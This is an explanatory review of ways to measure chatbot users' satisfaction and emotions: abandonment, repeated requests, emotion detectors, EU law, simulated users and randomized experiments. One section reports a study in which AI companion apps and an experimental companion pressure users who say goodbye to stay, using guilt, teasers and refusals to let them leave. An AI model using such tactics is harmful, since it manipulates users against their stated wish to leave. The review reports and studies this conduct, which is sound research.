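Search engine developers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. They used to assume that a user who clicked on nothing was dissatisfied. Li and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that many such users had read the answer on the results page, and called this good abandonment. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and sees it at the top has no reason to click. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, quote a 2009 estimate that 36% of abandoned searches on American phones were probably good, compared with 14.3% on desktop computers.

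Other departures have nothing to do with the service. *Leaving So Soon?* asked people why they had abandoned a search, sometimes at the moment they did it, and found that one in five abandonments was unrelated to satisfaction.

Williams and colleagues tried to separate good abandonment from bad using signals such as how far people swiped on their phones and how long an answer stayed on the screen. Their program was right 75% of the time. The individual signals were weak. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied, with correlations no stronger than -0.15, and total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction.

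A hotel can check whether a customer left its chatbot before or after the booking went through. But a customer who asks whether the hotel has parking, reads "yes" and closes the window looks the same in the log as one who gave up. This is probably a bigger problem for general-purpose assistants, since people often want information or advice from them, and no database records whether they got it.

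### Averages over the people who stay

Drop-off also distorts every other measure. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are happy and would rate it 4.5, and 400 are unhappy and would rate it 2.0. Each month, 10% of the happy users and half of the unhappy ones leave for good:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy users | 600 | 540 | 486 |
| Unhappy users | 400 | 200 | 100 |
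| Average rating | 3.50 | 3.82 | 4.07 |

The average rises by more than half a point although nobody has changed their rating. Even if the service got worse and every remaining user lowered their rating by 0.2, the average in month 3 would be 3.87, which looks like an improvement. This is called survivorship bias. It also occurs within conversations, because the average sentiment score at the twentieth turn covers only the people who are still talking. Researchers can address this by following the original 1,000 users and asking some of the 414 who left why they did.

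Companies usually count a user as lost after a set period without a visit, such as 30 days. The right period depends on how often people need the service. Under a 30-day limit, someone who books two hotels a year would be counted as lost for most of the year. Some users also return only because they have to, such as an employee who must request leave through a chatbot, however much they dislike it.

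### Repeating and interrupting

People often repeat themselves when a system has missed something. In the calls that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied, 8% to 10% of utterances were near-repeats, depending on how they measured similarity, compared with 2% to 4% in *EmoWOZ*. But people also repeat requests that worked. *IQ-Net* (Ling, Yao and colleagues, 2020), a study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, gives the example of a user who asks for the song "Five Little Ducks", hears it, and asks again two minutes later.

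Ling and colleagues log an interruption when the user speaks while Alexa is talking or playing something, soon after the previous request (within 45 seconds, for example), unless the user is only changing the volume. They log a termination when the user says something like "stop" within a similar period. These rules can't distinguish a user who stops the wrong song from one whose phone has rung. A caller may also interrupt because they have heard enough. *SpokenUS* (2026), a program that imitates users of phone systems, includes users who cut in with "Got it, that works" so that the booking can go ahead.

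In Ling and colleagues' tests, interruptions barely helped the program detect bad answers once it had its other inputs. Removing them changed its F1 by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while removing the time between requests lowered it by about 1.8 points.

### The next request as evidence about the last answer

Amazon's researchers have made the most systematic use of repeated requests. Ling and colleagues wanted to detect "defects", answers that a user would perceive as a failure. Human annotators labeled a large random sample of Alexa exchanges, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict the labels from the request, Alexa's answer and the user's next request. The next request can settle whether an answer was a defect. In one exchange, Alexa transcribed the request as "buy" and offered to order an item from the user's shopping cart. The user then said "bye-bye", suggesting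 that Alexa had misheard "bye".

| What the program used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Log data only (timing, interruptions, error codes and so on) | 74.3% |
| Log data, request and next request | 75.4% |
| Log data, request and answer | 78.1% |
| All of these | 78.9% |

The user's next request added less than a point on average once the program had Alexa's answer. An answer like "Sorry, I can't find that song" is already good evidence of a defect. The log data also included some information about what the user did next, so the table probably understates how much the user's reaction matters.

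Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, dispensed with annotators and learned corrections from three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. They grouped requests into sessions with gaps of at most 45 seconds. A session counted as a failure if it ended with the user saying "stop" or leaving after Alexa had failed to handle a request, and otherwise as a success. From these sessions they estimated how often one request led to another and how often each ended in success. Leaving aside users who go round in circles, the score for a possible correction is

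score = P(original request leads to the new one) × P(new request succeeds).

Suppose 5% of the people who say "play maj and dragons" succeed without making another request, 65% give up, and 30% go on to say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time. The correction scores 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, which is higher than the original request's 0.05. When the next customer asks for "maj and dragons", the system silently replaces the request with "play imagine dragons" before interpreting it.

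In live tests, this helped 11.8 times as often as it did harm and reduced the defect rate for the affected requests by more than 30%. A later version, described in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), ran in six languages and cut defects by up to 31% compared with the earlier approach.

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used the same behaviour to retrain the part of Alexa that interprets requests. If a user rephrased a failed request and the new wording worked, they assumed the interpretation of the second request was also right for the first. Evaluators compared the old and new versions on 2,000 requests. The new version was better on 367, worse on 196 and no different on 1,412. Most of the gain came from a few areas, such as general-knowledge questions, while shopping and smart-home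 requests hardly changed.

These are good results for fixing misunderstandings, but they don't measure how users felt. Ponnusamy and colleagues define success as the absence of failure, so an interaction counts as a success if the user puts up with the wrong song.

The next request is still harder to interpret with general-purpose assistants. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots. Among those that were neither positive nor negative, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some of the negative ones were complaints about correct refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two popular collections of conversations and notes that people in one of them had come to evaluate models, so a repeated question there may be part of a test.

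### Staying after a goodbye

Staying in a conversation, like leaving it, doesn't prove whether a user is satisfied. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner and earn more when people use them longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye.

Researchers first tested six apps with 200 short conversations each, in which GPT-4o played the user and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it.

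In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a goodbye message and received a randomly assigned reply. Afterwards they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 |
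| Grabs the user's arm and says no | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Every form of pressure kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye. Participants also rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they felt on reading the reply. Curiosity helped explain why "one more thing" worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five groups, but not the extra time, so some people apparently stayed just long enough to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant replied to the pressure, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

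A second experiment with 1,160 people tested only the "one more thing" reply. After a 15-minute chat, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but enjoyment was 57, compared with 58 for the plain goodbye. Results were similar after a five-minute chat.

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies almost certainly caused the extra engagement. It is less certain that anger and curiosity explain the effect, because participants reported those feelings only after the conversation had ended. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been more willing to stay than someone who needed to leave. And the "one more thing" reply was incomplete, so participants had to answer to hear the rest.

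A company that judged Jessie by time spent would pick the "one more thing" reply, even though it doesn't make the conversation more enjoyable, and its customers might not leave over it. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye, 74 for the arm-grabbing reply, and 43 for "one more thing".

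### Voice, face and physiology

Speech emotion detectors measure the pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and roughness of the voice, and ignore the words. Facial detectors track movements of features such as the brows and the corners of the mouth. Physiological detectors use heart rate, brain activity or the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. Few chatbot users wear the sensors these require. Conductance is a fairly good sign of arousal but a poor sign of valence, so it can't distinguish an excited user from a furious one.

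Developers trained many early detectors of emotion in speech on recordings of actors, who express one emotion at a time and make it obvious. These detectors often identified more than 80% of the actors' emotions correctly. In a 2009 competition based on recordings of children talking freely to a robot dog, the organisers' own program had an average recall of only 38% over five categories, where guessing would get 20%. In 2003, Anton Batliner and colleagues had also found that tone of voice became less reliable in dialogue systems as the situation became more realistic. They advised developers to look for trouble in the conversation, including repetitions, instead of particular emotions.

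Psychologists disagree about how reliably faces show emotion. Those in the tradition of Paul Ekman hold that a few emotions each have a typical expression that people everywhere share. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that the link is too loose to infer a feeling from a face. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only around 30% of the time, and they also scowl when concentrating. Defenders of a stronger link can cite a 2021 study in which Alan Cowen and colleagues analysed six million videos and found that certain expressions go with similar occasions around the world. That is evidence of a pattern across many people, but inferences from it could still be wrong about most individuals, so Barrett's objection matters more when using a face to judge whether a particular chatbot user is annoyed.

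### A robot that tried to evoke emotions

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) tested a face-based and a text-based emotion detector. Twenty adults aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot. GPT-4 wrote the robot's lines and was instructed to evoke a particular emotion without naming it. GPT-4 also analysed the user's words for emotion every three turns, while a separate program classified the user's facial expressions. After each conversation, users reported what they had felt.

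The face program classified 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger, although users mostly reported happiness, calm or attention. Dragut and colleagues call this a "poker face" effect, in which people looked serious because they were concentrating. When they excluded feelings that the program had no category for, its accuracy was 23.8% (apparently 5 of 21 conversations), compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Users reported happiness in 14 of those 21, so labelling every conversation as happiness would have scored 67%.

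The text analysis was right 45% of the time, with more categories to choose from. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases but usually missed calm and attention. It also confused emotions in a story with the user's current emotions, so it could label a user who described a past fright as afraid even if they now found it funny. Always answering "happiness" would have scored 35% here, so the text analysis had a modest advantage.

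The robot's attempts to evoke emotions had mixed results. In the first round, it tried to evoke anger, disgust, sadness or fear in 11 of the 20 users, but the most common feeling afterwards was attention. In the second, it tried to evoke happiness in everyone, and 12 users said they felt happy. There was no comparison group and the happiness round always came second, so some of these users may have grown used to the robot or enjoyed the lighter topics. Several users also misidentified the emotion the robot was trying to evoke, and eight times they mistook happiness for fear or disgust.

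The sample is small, and people may look more serious in a laboratory than at home. Still, a company that relied on the face program would have misread many contented people as unhappy and apologized to them.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover customer service, where the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires measures such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Companies that use it must also tell the people exposed to it.

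By definition, an emotion recognition system identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The words a customer types are not biometric data, so a program that looks for frustration in chat messages falls outside the definition. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 make the same distinction for the ban, which covers inferring emotions from the way someone types but not from what they write. Under the guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its employees.

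The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, so a company planning such a system needs to check the amended timetable.

Neither these rules nor the text exemption depends on accuracy. The law would regulate the robot study's face program more strictly than its text analysis, which worked better. This may be justified because people can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces, and a wrong guess about someone's anger can also do harm.

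A chatbot can apply emotional pressure at a goodbye without emotion recognition, because the user has announced that they are leaving. The AI Act separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but it is doubtful whether prolonging a chat by a minute qualifies. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most US state bills on chatbot safety concentrate on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. De Freitas and colleagues found that the pressure worked even though they had told participants that Jessie was an AI.

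## Simulated users that report an emotion at each turn

Neither logs nor facial expressions reliably show what a user felt. A user simulator is a program that plays the user so that developers can test or train a system without people. It can state an emotion after every reply, and it is cheap to run. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested each of their systems on 3,000 simulated conversations, but collected only 86 to 99 usable human ratings for each of the three systems they also tested with people.

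Simulators also let a developer test two versions of a chatbot on the same simulated user, with the same goal and personality, and subtract the results. The difference is the effect Y(a) − Y(b), which a developer can't observe in a person. But it is the effect on the simulator, so it is useful only if the simulator reacts roughly as people do.

### How EmoUS works

The best-documented simulator of this kind comes from Lin, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *EmoUS*. They call it the first to include user emotion in task-oriented dialogue, although *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) had already added an emotion module to a simulator that chose its actions by hand-written rules. EmoUS learns from data instead. At each turn it works as follows:

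1. It receives the user goal, the system's latest action, its own last three actions, the turn number and a persona. Actions are in a code that gives the intent, domain, type of information and value, such as "inform, hotel, name, Ashby". A persona might be "polite, excited about the attraction".
2. It picks one of the seven *EmoWOZ* labels, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral.
3. It chooses the user's next action, such as asking for a phone number.
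4. It writes a sentence that expresses the action and the emotion.

Lin and colleagues built EmoUS by training BART, a small language model, on *EmoWOZ*. They tested whether it could predict the labeled emotions in recorded conversations. This is harder than detecting emotion, because EmoUS has to predict the emotion before it receives the user's message. Its macro-F1 was 0.693 for sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and 0.501 for the specific emotions.

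The second figure depends heavily on the persona, since it fell to 0.299 without one. During training, the persona comes from the conversation itself, so a user who gets excited about a museum has "excited" in their persona from the start. If the test personas came from the test conversations in the same way, they contained part of the answer. In a new conversation, EmoUS draws its persona at random from those in the data.

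Researchers can also adjust how emotional EmoUS is by multiplying the probability of "neutral" by a weight. At a weight of 1.5, it never shows emotion. It predicts fear best at 0.95 and dissatisfaction best at 0.9, so no single weight is best for every emotion. Because average sentiment depends on the weight, a score of 0.3 means little by itself, and scores are comparable only between systems tested at the same weight.

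### Which system behaviours went with dissatisfaction

Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations between EmoUS and a system that had been trained with it, sorted the system's behaviour into six kinds and counted the emotions that followed:

| What the system did | Neutral | Dissatisfied | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed what the user had said | 86.0% | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Did not confirm it | 71.8% | 16.6% | 11.6% |
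| Asked for something the user had just said | 79.2% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Ignored a request | 27.1% | 65.0% | 7.9% |
| Answered a request | 51.5% | 4.1% | 44.4% |
| Repeated its previous action | 28.6% | 65.9% | 5.5% |

These figures can help a developer find a fault that the success rate hides. Suppose two hotel chatbots both complete 70% of bookings. Out of every 100 messages, the first answers a request in 90, ignores one in 5 and repeats itself in 5. The second answers in 70, ignores in 5 and repeats itself in 25. At the rates in the table, the expected number of dissatisfied reactions is

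First: 90 × 0.041 + 5 × 0.650 + 5 × 0.659 = 10.2

Second: 70 × 0.041 + 5 × 0.650 + 25 × 0.659 = 22.6.

About 16 of the second chatbot's 23 dissatisfied reactions follow a repeated action, so the developer should fix the repetition first. A script could count the repetitions without a simulator, but EmoUS also estimates how much each fault matters. PARADISE does something similar with its weights, but it needs a survey.

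EmoUS was trained on crowdworkers' labels, so the 65.9% mostly reflects how often readers see dissatisfaction after a repetition. If users often put up with something in silence, or resent something that readers overlook, its estimates will miss it. This makes one figure in the table suspect. Having to repeat something you have just said is a common complaint about chatbots, yet it drew dissatisfaction only 11.1% of the time, less often than a missing confirmation did. People may mind repeating themselves less than they claim, but a polite repetition is also the kind of complaint that the *EmoWOZ* detectors labeled neutral.

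Average sentiment also dipped around the sixth turn, which Lin and colleagues suggest may reflect impatience. Easy conversations may instead have ended by then, leaving the difficult ones. EmoUS also receives the turn number, so it could have learned to report more negative emotions at turn 6 regardless of what the system does. Lin and colleagues did not ask people whether the simulated emotions were right, and they leave this to future work.

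### Reading the system's words

EmoUS receives the same input whether the system writes "The Ashby is full" or "I'm so sorry, the Ashby is full", because both express the same action. It therefore can't be used to test tone. *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, langEmoUS, that reads the system's actual sentence. Its macro-F1 was slightly higher than EmoUS's, at 0.742 for sentiment and 0.521 for emotion.

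They used the simulator to compare EmoLoop, a system that recognised and expressed emotion, with a version that didn't, and then had people try both. The simulator correctly predicted the change in mood, with average sentiment rising from 0.337 to 0.405 and people's ratings rising from 3.85 to 4.15 out of 5. But it didn't predict the change in success. The success rate with simulated users did not change significantly (55.6% to 53.1%), while the share of people who said they had reached their goal rose from 79.8% to 91.7%.

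The 2025 paper allows a tougher test because it reports both simulated and human results for three systems. One is LUSTER, a newer system built on a language model and trained with emotional feedback. Another is LUSTER-base, the same system without the emotional parts or reinforcement learning.

| System | Simulated sentiment, average per turn | People's sentiment afterwards (1–5) | Simulated success | Success reported by people |
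|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 0.380 | 3.86 | 37.2% | 82.6% |
| LUSTER-base | 0.327 | 4.05 | 54.4% | 87.8% |
| LUSTER | 0.352 | 4.22 | 58.0% | 90.9% |

EmoLoop had the best sentiment score with the simulator but the worst with people. Simulated task success ranked the three systems in the same order as people's sentiment, so it predicted people's mood better here than simulated sentiment did. Three systems are too few to prove much, since two rankings of three agree by chance one time in six. The sentiment measures also differ, because the simulated score is averaged over every turn while people gave a single rating at the end. However, simulated sentiment was higher for the better of the two LUSTER versions, as it was for the better version of EmoLoop. It seems safer to use for comparing two versions of one system than for comparing systems built in different ways.

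One likely reason for the mismatch is that the human testers didn't write like langEmoUS. They were paid to complete a goal and used as few words as possible. One opened with "Train day sunday." and another with just "TrainID." The simulated user asked for a train in a complete sentence that included the day and destination. A system that handles full sentences well may do badly with fragments. EmoLoop answered the request for a Sunday train by listing ten trains from London King's Cross, although the user hadn't named a station.

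The sentiment scores are also coarse, since each turn can only be +1, 0 or −1. In one pair of conversations about the same train, LUSTER and LUSTER-base worded their replies differently but got identical sentiment scores at every turn. GPT-4o-mini judged LUSTER's version better, partly because it gave the number of trains, a detail a traveller may not have cared about.

### Language models that keep an emotion score

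More recent simulators don't need emotion-labeled conversations. The developer describes a person to a large language model and has it update an emotion score during the conversation. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the person's character, situation, goal for the conversation and hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. After each chatbot reply, the model reasons about how the person would react, updates the score, which can go up to 100, and writes the person's private thoughts and next message. The final score is the chatbot's grade.

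Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 100 conversations in which the simulated person wanted emotional support. Average scores for 18 models, most of them from late 2024 and early 2025, ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Models with similar averages could differ greatly in how their conversations ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 Preview averaged 62.9 and 62.7, but more of Gemini's conversations reached the top of the scale (34 against 23) and more ended below 10 (25 against 15).

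Zhang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the score is valid. The most prominent is a correlation of 0.82 with a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships in counselling. However, the language model DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, filled in the questionnaire, based on the private thoughts it had written while playing the user. The correlation therefore shows that the model was consistent with itself. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with other models gave similar rankings of the chatbots, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, so the results don't depend on one model's quirks, though all the models could share a bias.

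In a small human check, four annotators read 100 conversations up to a certain point and judged whether the user's emotion should go up or down. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time. This is good evidence that readers find the direction of the simulator's emotional changes plausible, but it doesn't test the size of the changes or whether anyone in that situation would feel them.

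*RLVER* (2025) turns the same score into a training reward. *EIBench* (2026) instead keeps separate scores for anger and trust, and its prompt specifies how far they may move in a turn:

- 1 or 2 points for a token gesture, such as a generic acknowledgement, or a harmless slip.
- 3 to 5 points for a reply that concretely addresses the user's concern or clearly mishandles it.
- 6 to 8 points for a reply that really changes the user's attitude or provokes a strong negative reaction.

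Before each answer, the model must also check whether the chatbot has offered anything new or only rephrased itself. These rules are sensible, and they make it harder to improve the simulated customer's mood with kind words alone. But they are the designers' assumptions about people, and the test can't confirm them because they are written into the prompt. If a generic apology hardly reduces the simulated customer's anger, that is because the designers decided it shouldn't.

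### Asking for a frustrated user

Developers often want to know how a system handles a user who is already annoyed. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why they can't test this by labeling old conversations that ended in frustration and using those labels to train a simulator that produces a "frustrated user" on request. The old system may have caused the frustration. A simulator trained to end up frustrated will do so even when a new system answers perfectly, so the test can't detect the improvement.

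In their example, customers buy 80% of the time when a shop assistant recommends item 1 and 20% when it recommends item 0. The old assistant recommended each half the time, so half of the recorded customers bought something. A simulator trained with the label "buys" or "doesn't buy" learns that half of customers are buyers. A new assistant that always recommends item 1 should sell to 80% of customers, but in the simulation it still sells to 50%.

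In principle, the developer could correct for this by giving each simulated conversation a weight, according to how much more or less likely it would be with real users. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the weights soon become useless. If the mismatch contributes a variance of at least η at every turn, then after T turns the variance of the weights is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1.

With η = 0.1, that is 0.61 after 5 turns and 5.73 after 20, so a few conversations would dominate the result.

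They recommend describing the user only by traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating the user's state each turn from what has already happened. The running scores in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* and *EIBench* follow the second approach, as do the emotions in EmoUS. The EmoUS personas do not, so a user who became abusive because the system kept failing would go into the training data as an impolite person, which is the same mistake on a smaller scale.

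Prompts can mix the two kinds of description. One caller in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice systems, is "easily frustrated when the agent does not resolve your requests immediately", so a good system could keep the caller calm. But the prompt also tells the model playing the caller to interrupt and use capital letters often, so the caller will show some anger however well the system performs.

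### Too polite and too easily pleased

Most simulated users have the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people and compared how the two groups wrote. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. It was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's, and switched to another approach in 19.1%, compared with 8.4% of people's.

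Simulated customers also gave higher ratings than people did. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. A company that relied on those ratings would overestimate how satisfied its customers are. The simulated ratings in *PersonaCUABench* also seldom matched people's exactly, though they were usually close.

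Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators on overall similarity to people, using a 100-point scale, and found that models with higher general ability were not consistently more realistic. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate users did worse than most general-purpose ones. Adding the researchers' findings to a prompt for GPT-5-mini made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining two simulators that missed different kinds of behavior narrowed the gap somewhat.

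*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used a more specific test, disagreement. It took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

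That simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 21% of the time when the assistant's position was judged correct and 49% when it was judged wrong. Real users objected 19% and 24% of the time. Being contradicted seems to bother people whether or not they are mistaken, so a simulator that mostly objects to errors will underestimate how much a correct but unwelcome answer annoys them. But another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so developers have to check the particular simulator they use.

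### Patience and quitting

Lin and colleagues built EmoUS partly because they worried that systems trained with unemotional simulators would lose users once released. They didn't test whether their simulated users quit when real ones would, which is probably where simulators are weakest. Most benchmarks assign the simulated user a goal in its instructions, so it can't decide to give up that goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with records of who actually bought something, and found the distortion concentrated among the people a company most needs to understand, the customers who did not buy.

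Letting the simulator leave doesn't solve the problem, because it may leave for the wrong reasons. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) studied simulated users who browse pages of recommendations and have an assigned activity level. Those with low activity often left early, largely regardless of the pages' quality. The proposed remedy is to derive a quality standard from the real user's history and have the simulator compare each page with it before deciding whether to stop.

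A developer can also measure the burden on users without simulating feelings or exits. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded sessions with coding assistants and has them repeat the work with a new assistant. It multiplies the success score by

(messages the real user sent + 1) / (messages the simulated user sent + 1),

leaving out the opening request in both cases. If the real user needed 3 further messages and the simulated one needs 7, the factor is 4/8, so a fully successful session scores 0.5. This would have separated the two hotel bookings that got the same success score. It still assumes that the simulated user speaks up about as readily as the real one did, and a simulator that quietly accepts mistakes would make an assistant look less demanding than it is.

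### A deliberately bad shop assistant

The most direct way to check a simulator is to make a system worse and see whether simulated and real users react alike. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConvApparel* with 897 people shopping for clothes. They randomly assigned each of the 4,146 conversations to a good assistant or, about one time in five, to one that misread keywords, talked about trivia and searched the catalogue badly. After each conversation, the shoppers reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn.

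Frustration apparently made up a 0.16 share of ratings with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while satisfaction made up 0.23 and 0.38. Both differences were highly significant. People also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference could have been due to chance, so their feelings distinguished the two assistants more clearly than their choices did.

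Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it got too annoyed. The second also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on the human conversations. When the second and third had learned only from conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one, they reported more frustration, asked more questions and accepted less, much as people had. The simulator with only a prompt adapted less realistically. This is the best evidence so far that a simulator can predict how users will react to a fault that is new to it, but it covers only one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop.

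A program trained to tell the three simulators apart from people was right 99% of the time, and even a simple one that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulator may not need to sound human to react in a human way. But the frustration scores also came from a language model that read the simulated conversations, and that model had exaggerated the difference between the two assistants on human conversations.

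The model was also poor at judging how individual people had felt. Its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.17 with shoppers' own reports of frustration, and human readers did no better, at 0.12. The model and the human readers agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.49. This is a problem for EmoUS and langEmoUS because they learned emotions from readers' labels, so they could reproduce those labels perfectly and still be wrong about most users.

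Zhou and colleagues suggest a practical compromise in which simulators are used to compare systems widely, and people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. To measure emotion, those people should report their own feelings, because a second set of readers would probably agree with the first.

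## Experiments on how service chatbots change people's emotions

Experiments with people are the most direct way to find out whether a chatbot's behaviour changes how its users feel. To attribute an emotion to a response, a company needs to randomly assign comparable groups of users to different chatbot behaviours and measure their emotions before and after. Without a comparison group, a chatbot that has no effect can appear to soothe angry customers.

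### Extreme moods fade without help

People who arrive very upset are usually having a worse moment than is normal for them, so many will feel better a few minutes later whatever the chatbot does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average mood and the spread of moods stay the same during the chat, then

expected later mood = average + r × (mood on arrival − average),

where r is the correlation between the two moods. Suppose the average is +0.1 on a scale from -1 to +1, and r is 0.5. A chatbot that affects nobody would produce these results:

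| Mood on arrival | Expected mood at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.35 | +0.45 |
| +0.1 | +0.10 | 0 |
| +0.8 | +0.45 | −0.35 |

Suppose the company adds an apology, and customers who arrived at -0.8 leave at -0.30. Their mood has improved by 0.50, but 0.45 of that would have happened without the apology. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because some customers whom a detector scores at -0.8 were never that upset and will probably score closer to average next time.

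To correct for this, the company can randomly assign half of the upset customers to get the apology and the other half to get plain replies. Extreme moods fade equally in both groups, so the difference at the end is the effect of the apology. Random assignment makes it unnecessary to measure mood on arrival, but doing so makes the estimate more precise. If mood on arrival and mood at the end correlate at r = 0.5, adjusting for mood on arrival removes a quarter of the variance (r² = 0.25), so the company needs about a quarter fewer customers. The company can also use the arrival measure to see whether an apology works differently on angry and calm people.

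Many experiments on service chatbots measure satisfaction or intention to buy instead of emotion, and they do so only after the conversation. They can show that one chatbot behaviour gets better ratings than another, but not that it made people feel better.

### Errors, delays and loops

Experimenters can frustrate people fairly easily. Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, had 70 people play an adventure game for five minutes. For half of them, the character repeatedly froze while the clock kept running, as if the network were slow. These players rated their frustration about half a standard deviation higher than the others. In a study by Meshi and colleagues, shoppers assigned to a deliberately bad assistant also reported more frustration, so the effect isn't limited to old technology.

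People seem to get angrier as an assistant keeps misunderstanding them. Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Feelings*, asked 394 people to talk to a bank's AI voice assistant about a missing transfer of $500. In half the conversations, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood the caller before solving the problem. When it stayed polite but ignored the caller's feelings, voice-analysis software detected slowly rising anger.

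The game experiment also produced a result that would mislead a company relying on usage figures. Everyone then played a second game, which had no delays but was boring by design, and could stop after three minutes. Players who had experienced delays in the first game played the second one longer than those who hadn't. Klein and colleagues attributed this to the pleasant surprise of a game that worked.

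### Acknowledging frustration

Klein and colleagues, who published a full account in 2002, mainly wanted to know whether a computer could relieve the frustration it had caused. Between the two games, players filled in one of three questionnaires on the screen:

- One asked nothing about feelings or problems.
- One let players describe what had gone wrong and how they felt.
- One also responded. It told frustrated players that they sounded frustrated, asked if that was right, sympathised and apologised for the computer's part in it.

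Players who got the response played the second game longer, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations compared with those whose feelings the computer had ignored and 1.2 compared with those who had only vented. Letting players vent did not make them play longer than ignoring their feelings did.

These effects are large, but playing time is not a direct measure of mood. The response also lengthened play among people who had experienced no delays, with no significant difference between the two groups, although Klein and colleagues had expected it to work by relieving frustration. Players may have liked the computer more because of its considerate response, or felt obliged to play a little longer. The experiment is reasonable evidence that acknowledging a problem without fixing it can improve people's behaviour towards a machine, but weaker evidence that it improves how they feel.

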